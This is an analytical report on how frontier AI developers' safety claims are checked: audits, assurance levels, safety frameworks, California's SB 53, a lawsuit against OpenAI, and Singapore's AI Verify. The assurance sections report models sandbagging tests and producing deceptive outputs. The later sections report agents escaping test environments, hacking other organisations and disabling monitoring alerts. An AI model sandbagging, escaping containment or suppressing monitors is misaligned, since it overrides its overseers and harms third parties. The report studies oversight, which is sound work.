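# Verifying AI developers' safety measures: joint public-private schemes and developer self-assessment

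## What it takes to check a developer's safety claims

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their safety measures are anything they do to reduce the risk from their models, including tests, safeguards, security, monitoring and rules for release. They make public claims about these measures, but most of the evidence stays inside the companies. Assurance is an outsider's justified confidence that a safety claim is true. Other industries have argued for decades about how to produce assurance and who should do the work, and governments and AI companies are now having the same argument.

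In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The pledge is voluntary, and outside evaluators still have no uniform rules, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The same month, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argued that safety claims about AI systems still rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce or on assessors that companies select. This slightly overstates the problem, since government institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States have tested some models before release, but it fits most of the published evidence.

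### One claim, taken apart

Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards stop its model from helping with biological weapons. To confirm this, an assessor would have to examine the model, the safeguards, the test records and the company's decisions. The concern is practical, since Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*.

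An assessor first has to test the model itself, because its abilities determine how strong the safeguards need to be. This requires a version without safeguards, to show what a user could get from the model if they failed. If that version would not help someone make a weapon, weak safeguards do little harm. However, a low test score does not prove that the model lacks an ability. The testers may have failed to draw it out, or the model may have performed below its ability during the test, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers also usually have several versions of a model, including older versions, versions for particular customers and research versions with fewer restrictions. A good result for the flagship product is weak evidence about the others.

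The next step is to check the safeguards. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines misuse safeguards as technical interventions that developers use to prevent people from eliciting harmful information or actions. Examples include training the model to refuse and adding a classifier, a separate program that scans questions and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. AISI offers five principles that form a step-by-step plan for assessing safeguards, with a template for developers to fill in, and intends the process to work for any kind of misuse. The obvious test is to have skilled people try to get past the safeguards and record how far they get.

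An attack on the public product can miss a gap elsewhere in a developer's safeguards. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in its own Risk Report. For 11 months, the company's bioweapon classifiers were off in 133 million exchanges with contractors. Somebody who tested the ordinary product during those months would probably have found the filters running and had no reason to suspect a problem. Anthropic did report the gap itself, but only after it had issued a more favourable verdict in February, which the Risk Report downgraded.

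An assessor checking the test records has to establish that the company ran the tests it describes, ran them on the model it released, and did not report only the favourable results. The surest way is to repeat a sample of the tests. The company's decisions are harder to examine and perhaps matter more. An assessor would want to know who judged the results good enough, what threshold they applied, whether they were under pressure to meet a commercial deadline, whether anyone on the safety team objected, and who has the authority to switch a filter off later.

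A safety case can join these pieces. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* works through an example for misuse safeguards, so that a developer can base a decision on test results. Writing such an argument shows that the word "stop" in the original sentence is a problem, because no safeguard stops everyone. Until somebody specifies which users, how much help and how many hours of determined effort, nothing could show the claim to be false, so no assessor can confirm it.

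### Who checks, and on what terms

In self-assessment, the developer judges its own safety measures, by choice or because a law requires it. In third-party assessment, a body that is neither the developer nor its customer judges them. In co-regulation, a public authority and private bodies share the work of setting, checking and enforcing standards. Two schemes with the same label can differ a great deal in practice, and the answers to six questions show how.

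| Question | Self-assessment | Third-party assessment | Co-regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The developer, unless a law does | The developer, the assessor or a standards body | Public authority and private bodies between them |
| Who assesses? | The developer's staff | An outside body | Company staff, private assessors or officials, under public oversight |
| Who chooses and pays the assessor? | The developer | Often the developer | The developer, the authority or a common fund, depending on the scheme |
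| What may the assessor see? | In principle, everything | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Whatever the law or the authority requires |
| What do they publish? | What the developer selects, plus any legal minimum | What the contract permits | What the scheme requires |
| What follows from a bad finding? | The developer decides | The developer decides, unless a customer or a law makes a pass compulsory | The authority can demand changes or impose penalties |

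Third-party assessment does not necessarily remove the conflict of interest in self-assessment, as the middle column shows. Evaluators of frontier models mostly work under confidential contracts, each with its own terms, and depend on the developer's goodwill for access and sometimes for money. NPR found a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess. Where the company both chooses and pays its assessor, an arrangement known as auditee-pays, experience with pollution audits gives reason to expect lenient verdicts.

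### Rules that companies write and the state enforces

Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*, describes self-regulation as ranging from private arrangements that make no use of legal rules to delegated rules that the state enforces. What Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, called enforced self-regulation is near the state-enforced end. "Enforced" means both that the state requires the company to regulate itself and that the state can punish breaches of the rules the company wrote.

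Under this scheme, each company would draft rules to fit its own circumstances. A public agency approves them or sends them back as too weak, and it may not approve rules that fall below the legislature's minimum. Public interest groups can comment on the draft. The company then sets up its own inspection group, independent of management, which does most of the routine checking at the company's expense. Government inspectors mainly check that this group is independent and tough enough. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the agency, and a director who fails to do so is criminally liable. Companies too small to afford such a group would remain under direct government inspection.

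The argument for leaving so much of the checking to the company is that the state cannot do it all. Even in nuclear power, according to Ayres and Braithwaite, US inspectors monitored only 1 or 2 percent of safety-related activities a year. Company inspectors can also check more thoroughly. At one Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, which Braithwaite visited for his fieldwork, three inspectors from headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew he was coming. A quality manager elsewhere in the industry tested his laboratory's staff by slipping understrength samples into their work, which a government inspector had no legal authority to do. The more reputable drug companies already had strong compliance groups, so these examples show what company inspectors can do, but not how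 often they do it.

The book warns that companies that are better able to regulate themselves "are not necessarily more willing" to do so. A voluntary programme will stop violations that cost the company money, and some that cost it nothing, but management will commonly ignore its recommendations when they become expensive. This is the reason for both the duty to report when management overrules an inspector and the threat of prosecution.

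Ayres and Braithwaite distinguish enforced self-regulation from co-regulation, which they define as self-regulation by an industry association with some government oversight. The table uses "co-regulation" in a wider sense that includes enforced self-regulation. As in self-assessment, the company's own staff do most of the assessing and the company pays them, but the state approves the standard and a bad finding has legal consequences.

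Frontier developers already have something like the company-written rules in their published safety frameworks, which set out the risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. Enforced self-regulation would add an agency with the power to reject a weak framework and to punish a breach of an approved one. The agency would need officials who can tell a weak framework from a strong one, and governments have trouble hiring and keeping people with that knowledge. Ayres and Braithwaite present the model as one option among several and say its merits depend on the industry and its history.

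### What a pass is worth

Under any scheme, an outsider usually learns only that the developer passed. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the confidence that a pass justifies. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose that 80% of safeguards are adequate before anyone checks them, and that every assessor passes 95% of the adequate ones. Assessors differ only in *f*, the share of inadequate safeguards that they also pass. Then

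P(adequate, given a pass) = (0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × *f*)

If 80 of 100 safeguards are adequate and every assessor passes 76 of those 80, the value of a pass depends on *f*, the share of inadequate safeguards the assessor also passes. A lenient assessor with *f* at 70% passes 14 of the 20 inadequate safeguards, so 76 of its 90 passes are correct, and a pass raises confidence that a safeguard is adequate from 80% to 84%. A strict assessor with *f* at 20% passes only 4 inadequate safeguards, so a pass raises confidence to 95%. A nominally independent assessor might still pass 60% of inadequate safeguards, perhaps because the developer chose it and showed it little. It would pass 12 of the 20, and its pass would raise confidence to 86%, only two points more than the lenient assessor's.

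The assessor's formal status therefore matters only to the extent that it lowers *f*. An assessor that passed 95% of adequate and inadequate safeguards alike would leave confidence at 80%, however long its report. The difference between strict and lenient assessors also grows when there is less initial reason for trust. If only half of all safeguards were adequate, a pass from a lenient assessor would justify 58% confidence, and a pass from a strict one 83%.

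Nobody knows the real value of *f* for AI safeguards. Measuring it would require a separate way to find out which safeguards were inadequate, and a safeguard can look adequate for a long time if no serious attacker has tried to defeat it. People can still judge the conditions that plausibly raise or lower *f*, such as the assessor's time, access and dependence on the developer.

### Four levels of assurance

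In January 2026, Miles Brundage and a large group of co-authors proposed a scale for those conditions. Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, now heads the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). AVERI describes itself as a think tank and is not looking for audit customers, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). But its funders include the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed an insurance standard for AI and would presumably gain from a market in audits.

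Brundage and his co-authors argue that publication alone cannot provide assurance, however much a developer publishes. Some of the riskiest systems may never reach the public, because the developer uses them only internally or gives them to selected customers with fewer restrictions. Details of safeguards and weapons risks can help the people the safeguards are meant to stop, so a responsible developer will withhold some of those details. As systems grow more complex, their final outputs reveal less about how they work, and a more capable model may produce deceptive outputs or underperform in tests. The underlying problem is that developers have an interest in the result of any check, and disinterested outsiders usually lack the access that developers have.

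Developers make part of the same argument. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives misuse and commercial sensitivity as reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety, and the company has begun to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to internal systems and staff. Commercial sensitivity is a convenient reason for a company to give, and outsiders cannot directly tell whether an omission is necessary. This is another reason to let someone independent read the full record.

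The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The dates and costs are its estimates from January 2026, and it describes the cost figures as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration and cost | What the assessor gets | What the assessor can still miss | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Ability to query several model versions and switch filters on and off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Already |
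| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Partial access to model internals; samples of training and test logs; safety cases; decision records; interviews across departments | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Possibly early 2027, with significant investment |
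| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the computing hardware; unannounced inspections by several separate teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027, with significant investment |

The levels differ mainly in how much the assessor takes on the company's word. At AAL-1, the assessor trusts the company on nearly everything it cannot test from outside. At AAL-2, the assessor relies chiefly on direct evidence, but still assumes that its samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving it. At AAL-3, the assessor drops most of that trust, and someone other than the audited company must provide the funding. An AAL-4 assessment should hold up even against a company that cheats with great resources and skill. It is modeled on the verification of arms-control treaties, and one intended use is in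 an agreement between the United States and China.

For the claim about biological weapons, an AAL-1 assessor could attack the filters on one product and report finding no serious flaw in a few weeks of trying. An AAL-2 assessor would also repeat some of the developer's own tests, confirm that the tested model is the one in use, and read the records of the release decision. An AAL-1 assessor would very likely miss a gap like the one in Anthropic's contractor traffic, because it lay outside the public product. An AAL-2 assessor would find it only if the samples happened to include that traffic. The assessor has standing authority to look everywhere only at AAL-3.

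The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It counts the nonprofit evaluator METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult at the time of writing and AAL-4 as infeasible, so the highest level of assurance, which would satisfy someone who suspects the developer of lying, was still a research goal.

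More access also does not fix weak test methods. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure that results are informative much beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, added that results vary more for a whole system than for a single model, and more still for several systems acting together. An assessor at AAL-3 could read the logs of every attack on the bioweapon filters and would still have to estimate how well the filters would work against an attack that nobody had tried.

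## Developers assessing themselves: safety frameworks, system cards and California's SB 53

Frontier developers assess most of their safety measures themselves, with no outside assessor, using their own safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues counted twelve companies that had published a framework since the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, where governments asked developers to commit to having one (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

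### From threshold to system card

The company first sets a threshold, the level of ability at which it will treat a model as dangerous. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reached the "High" threshold for biology if it could give novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. The "Critical" threshold included a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

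Stelling and colleagues, working at the nonprofit SaferAI, propose that a company first set a risk tolerance, the highest probability it will accept for a harm of a given size. The company then pairs a measure of the model's danger with a measure of how well the safeguards work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model contributes to an attack that kills 1,000 people. It estimates that the chance stays below that limit as long as novices using the model complete fewer than 30% of the steps in a laboratory planning exercise. At 30% or more, its filters must withstand 500 hours of experts trying to break them. If the company cannot build filters that good, it pauses development or keeps the model off the market.

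Much of the value of these numbers is that an outsider could dispute them. Real frameworks are rarely specific enough for that. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and their thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable definition.

Next the company tests the model, often in several versions as training goes on, and decides whether the results put it over the threshold. That decision takes a lot of judgement, because a model might answer written questions about virology better than most virologists and still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. A company that is unsure can apply the stronger safeguards anyway, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

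The developer then chooses and tests safeguards and decides whether to release the model. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. Finally, the developer publishes a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which cover the risks from its models more broadly than a system card for a single release.

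Because one company takes all these steps, an early mistake can go uncorrected. If the company sets the threshold too high, its system card will report no problem even if its staff test carefully and honestly.

### The case for leaving it to the developer

The developer's staff know how they trained the model, which behaviour surprised them, and which tests gave odd results. They can examine every version, including those that no customer will ever use. They can test a new version the day it exists and change it the next week, whereas even the lightest audit on the scale that Brundage and his co-authors proposed takes weeks to months. Because models change so fast, an outside report may describe a system that the company has already replaced.

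Keeping tests inside the company also limits how many people see dangerous information. A serious test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon has to cover the steps where amateurs usually fail, and a list of those steps would help an amateur.

These are good reasons to have developers do most of the testing, but they are weaker as reasons to let developers make the final judgment. The drug company inspectors Braithwaite observed also knew more than the government's, but he and Ayres still wanted the state to approve the rules and punish breaches.

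Self-assessment can still hold back a product. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a flagship launch planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters reported the decision, citing the Wall Street Journal, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*.

The Astra decision shows that a developer's own tests can stop a release, but it is hard to generalise from this case about how often they do. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, so by September the company had unusually strong reasons not to release a model that overstepped its instructions. Outsiders also have no list of the models that companies have held back, or of those they released despite similar results.

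### Rules the company can rewrite

In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In earlier versions, the company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

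The argument has some force. If the company in second place paused, it might achieve little beyond moving its customers and researchers to the company in third. But every developer that is not clearly ahead can use the same argument, and each judges for itself how large its lead is. If all developers reason this way, none will pause. OpenAI's 2025 framework had a similar clause, which let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

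Two months before Anthropic's change, Stelling and colleagues had warned that several companies already measured risk relative to competitors, which could weaken standards across the industry, and that some had softened earlier commitments without clear justification. Anthropic at least made its change openly and explained it. Ayres and Braithwaite expected management to ignore safety recommendations once they became expensive, and Anthropic would answer that its argument was about safety, not expense. An outsider has trouble telling which reason applies, because a company would decide against pausing either way.

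### Grading the promises

Two groups of researchers have used public documents to grade companies on their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined sixteen companies that had signed up to eight commitments between July 2023 and July 2024. These included testing models before release, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reporting publicly on what the models can do. The researchers turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on what it had disclosed about its conduct.

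OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was slightly above half. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven of the sixteen companies scoring zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it gets the same score as one that leaves them exposed. Some of that silence may be prudent, but it leaves the public unable to tell whether the company kept its promise.

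Stelling and colleagues scored the promises in the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a supporting quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion, was 54%.

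| Part of the framework | What it should contain | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known risks, a search for unknown ones, and how each could lead to harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | A risk tolerance and measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards specified in advance, with checks that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who can object, and who audits | 20% | 75% |

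Some of the low scores are excusable because the field is young. Nobody can yet reliably predict what the next model will be able to do, and safeguards against loss of control are still largely an open research problem. The field's youth does not excuse low scores on governance, where the gap between the median and the peer ceiling is widest, because a company can appoint a senior risk officer or involve its internal auditors without any scientific advance. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit.

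Vague wording was another common weakness. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". They often left unclear who had the final say. No outsider could show that a company had broken such a promise. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be more useful for a company's own planning than for helping others hold it to account.

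The scoring criteria are open to dispute because they come from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is also one of the graders, and a company that prefers another approach to risk could lose marks for that alone. The researchers also acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement, that they checked whether commitments were present rather than how good they were, and that a company's practice may differ from its documents. Neither study had access to the companies' internal operations, so a developer with excellent documents and careless staff would have done well in both.

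### When companies keep their word

Research on factory pollution gives better evidence about conduct, because US regulators inspect plants and record what they find. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) asked under what conditions a company's commitment to police itself led to better compliance. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. Some of these facilities had made such a commitment under a US Environmental Protection Agency programme that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations.

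Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions. Steady inspection therefore seems to make self-policing more effective than threatening companies into making commitments. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through, which weakens the case for using self-regulation to reform poor performers. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

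The comparison with AI is loose, because a Clean Air Act inspector has legal limits to enforce and instruments to measure emissions, while an AI inspector would have much less to go on. The study is also observational, so an unmeasured difference between the facilities may explain part of the result. Still, the White House commitments met only one of the study's two conditions. Companies made them without an explicit threat of sanctions, but no regulator then checked whether they kept them. The finding about competitors also bears on Anthropic's argument for dropping its pledge, since a developer that fears losing ground to careless rivals has less reason to break a promise if someone is monitoring those rivals too.

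### SB 53 turns the promises into duties

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. The law lets companies assess themselves but requires them to write down their rules, follow them and report on the results.

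| What the developer must produce | Which developers | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | Large ones | Review at least once a year; publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days | The public |
| A transparency report on each new model | All; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part | At or before release | The public |
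| A summary of catastrophic risks from using models internally | Large ones | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| A report on any critical safety incident | All | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police |

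A system card can serve as the transparency report if it contains the information the law requires. Developers may black out parts of the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the kind of material removed and the reason, as far as those concerns allow.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The law protects employees who work on such risks if they report a danger to the authorities.

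SB 53 sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. A large developer can be penalized for failing to publish a required document, making a forbidden statement, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own framework. By penalizing the last of these, SB 53 goes beyond disclosure and makes a company's voluntary commitments legally enforceable.

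SB 53 is close to the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite described, except that no agency can reject a weak framework. The threat of a fine for breaking a promise therefore gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep promises vague, since writing "may consider" carries less legal risk than writing "will". Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the legal document. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy. A company can even weaken the legal document and still comply, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification in time. Requiring a justification would at least address the unexplained changes that Stelling and colleagues found.

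It is also unclear what counts as breaking a framework, as Stelling and colleagues noted before the law took effect. In February 2026, according to Fortune, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cyber capability, and its framework appeared to require safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level. The company called the wording ambiguous and said the requirement was meant for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. An agency that approved frameworks in advance might have resolved the ambiguity before the release.

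SB 53's duty to report incidents is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model to get around its developer's controls or monitoring also counts, but only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. An agent that escapes its test environment and breaks into another company's servers without hurting anyone could fall outside both definitions.

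### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contains one claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and one under its public nuisance law, which covers harm to a community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim is under SB 53, but the Unfair Competition Law can treat breaches of other statutes as "unlawful" practices, so SB 53 could still play a part. The older laws also have the practical advantage that a judge can order a company to change how it operates, whereas SB 53 relies on fines.

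Much of the complaint concerns the difference between what OpenAI said about its safety measures and what it did. The company assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta alleges that when it trained and tested new models, it deliberately left out or removed the safeguards used in its public ones, in an environment it should have known was flawed. In the weeks before the attack, it allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI itself says it learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it. Bonta also says that OpenAI broke its internal policies, which is punishable under SB 53 if the policies are part of a published framework.

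If these allegations are true, they undercut the best argument for self-assessment, that the developer knows most about its own systems. In July, the victim knew about the attack before the developer did. The attack also came from experimental models, before any release decision, so readers would have learned little about the danger from a system card on a public product's safeguards. SB 53 requires large developers to assess the risks of using their models internally, but the summaries go to a state office and the public does not see them.

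Bonta describes the attack as one of many. The complaint mentions intrusions into code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases with sensitive health information, and an attack in which agents gained administrator access to critical systems at OpenAI. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that this is the company's own count of such cases and does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

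The state had trouble finding out more. Bonta says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Bonta is the company's opponent, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. But the state is far from the close surveillance in Short and Toffel's study. Bonta had to ask the company for its records and then argue about what it left out, whereas an air pollution inspector can visit the plant.

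OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed out that since July it had published a technical report, commissioned and published a separate independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened its research safeguards and created a framework for finding and disclosing further misbehaviour by its models (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). These steps may well reduce the risk from future tests, but they do not answer the claim that OpenAI's earlier assurances were misleading, which no court has yet ruled on.

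Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for a company of this size. The total could be much larger if the court counted misleading statements or the people who received them. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and he wants a court order to change its practices. Such an order could restrict OpenAI's control over how it contains experimental models, while SB 53 leaves those decisions to the developer.

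## Singapore and China: assessments designed by the state and begun by the company

Under California's SB 53, a large developer writes the framework it assesses itself against. In Singapore and China, public bodies write the framework and the company does the first round of testing. Testing is voluntary in Singapore, and a company that does it doesn't have to go any further. In China, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public generally has to send its results to a regulator, which then does its own review.

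### The AI Verify checklist

Singapore launched AI Verify in May 2022 as a pilot for companies that wanted to show they used AI responsibly. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media, developed it with the Personal Data Protection Commission. AI Verify consists of a testing framework and a software toolkit. A company can use both on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send its models or data elsewhere.

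The framework covers eleven principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and the wellbeing of society and the environment. The online version, AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, divides them into 106 process checks, with 17 on safety and only one on explainability. Each check has an outcome, a step towards it, and the evidence that would show the company took that step. In one check, the step is to log everything that goes into and comes out of the model, and the evidence is the log. The company marks each check "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and can add an explanation.

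In some checks, the company sets its own standard. To test a model's consistency, the company gives it the same input several times and checks whether the outputs stay within limits the system's owner accepts, according to the AI Verify Foundation's full text. If the owner accepts wide limits, the company can truthfully mark "Yes" for a fairly inconsistent model.

The original toolkit also contains three technical tests for traditional models, such as those that sort loan applicants. An explainability test ranks the inputs by their influence on the model's predictions. A robustness test alters the data and measures how far accuracy falls, and a fairness test compares error rates between groups such as men and women. IMDA extended the framework to generative AI in May 2025. Companies can use a separate toolkit, Project Moonshot, to test applications built on language models for biased and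 harmful output.

### A report with no verdict

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) illustrates the report an assessment produces, using an invented company whose model predicts which borrowers will default. The summary page lists three out of three technical tests as "successfully run", which means only that the software finished, not that the model passed. In the robustness test, the model's accuracy fell from 50% on the original data to 26% on the altered data, and the response was to suggest adding noise to the training data and reviewing the deployment.

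The process checks produced 32 "Yes", 29 "No" and 24 "Not Applicable" answers. The company gave no reason for the gaps in explainability and data governance, and the toolkit produced the report anyway. For the fairness test, the company chose which characteristic to examine (gender) and which measures of error to use. If the company considers the difference between the groups acceptable, the toolkit recommends no further action. All the data are made up, so the poor results are not evidence about real users of AI Verify, but they show that results this poor do not lead to a fail.

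The Ministry of Communications and Information acknowledged these limits in *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022), which states that AI Verify does not define ethical standards or guarantee that a tested system is safe or free from bias. A report therefore shows, at most, that a company ran certain tests with certain results and claims to hold evidence for the boxes it marked "Yes". Only an unmodified report from the toolkit counts as an AI Verify report. This discourages a company from editing the results afterwards, but does not stop it from entering a false "Yes".

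An outside auditor can use the same checklist and ask to see the evidence, and the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) provides for independent assessment as well as self-assessment. Even without an auditor, the report is useful to a careful reader, because a list of 29 things a company has not done is more informative than a certificate. But the company decides who receives the report, and a company with 29 gaps has an obvious reason not to share it.

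### The companies that help write the tests

IMDA later set up the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary, to draw on expertise from around the world. IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* explains that the technology for testing AI was still young. The foundation had 200 member organisations by its 2025 pilot. Ten companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, had tried the toolkit or commented on it before its launch.

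This arrangement brings in people who know where AI systems fail in practice. It also lets companies influence the tests that they or their customers will use, and they benefit from tests they can already pass. They have little to gain from weakening AI Verify while it is voluntary and a poor result has no consequences. They would have more to gain if a government or a large customer began to require a good report. IMDA has already mapped the framework onto an international standard for managing AI and onto guidance from the US standards agency NIST, partly to help businesses meet their obligations in Singapore and the US.

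### Seventeen applications, sixteen testers

In February 2025, IMDA and the foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which, unlike a self-assessment, used outside testers. It matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places, and the applications covered ten industries, including banking and healthcare.

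The AI Verify Foundation required the application to be in use or intended for use, which ruled out demonstrations. The tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application, and had to test the whole application as well as any underlying model. A hospital's tool for summarising patient records might fail because it retrieves the wrong patient's file, which a test of the language model alone would not detect.

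Twelve of the 17 applications were for an organisation's own staff and five for outside users. Fifteen produced summaries, the most common task, and 13 retrieved documents for the model to base its answers on, according to a brochure from the AI Verify Foundation (2025). Most of the organisations were concerned with accuracy and robustness, compliance with the rules of their industry, and harmful content. These are a customer's concerns, and none of them involves showing that a model cannot help someone build a biological weapon, which depends mostly on the developer of the underlying model.

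The organisers concluded that deciding what to test was hard, because it depended on how the application was used, and that nobody had suitable test data ready. The testers rarely used standard benchmarks, except to look for harmful content in applications open to outside users. They mostly wrote questions for the application being tested, and many added deliberate attacks or simulations of unusual cases. They relied mainly on human reviewers and other language models to judge the answers. The organisers considered the models necessary because people cannot read everything, but warned that experts must design these automated checks carefully and compare their results with human judgement. They recommended examining the steps inside an application as well as its final output, and considered this essential for agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

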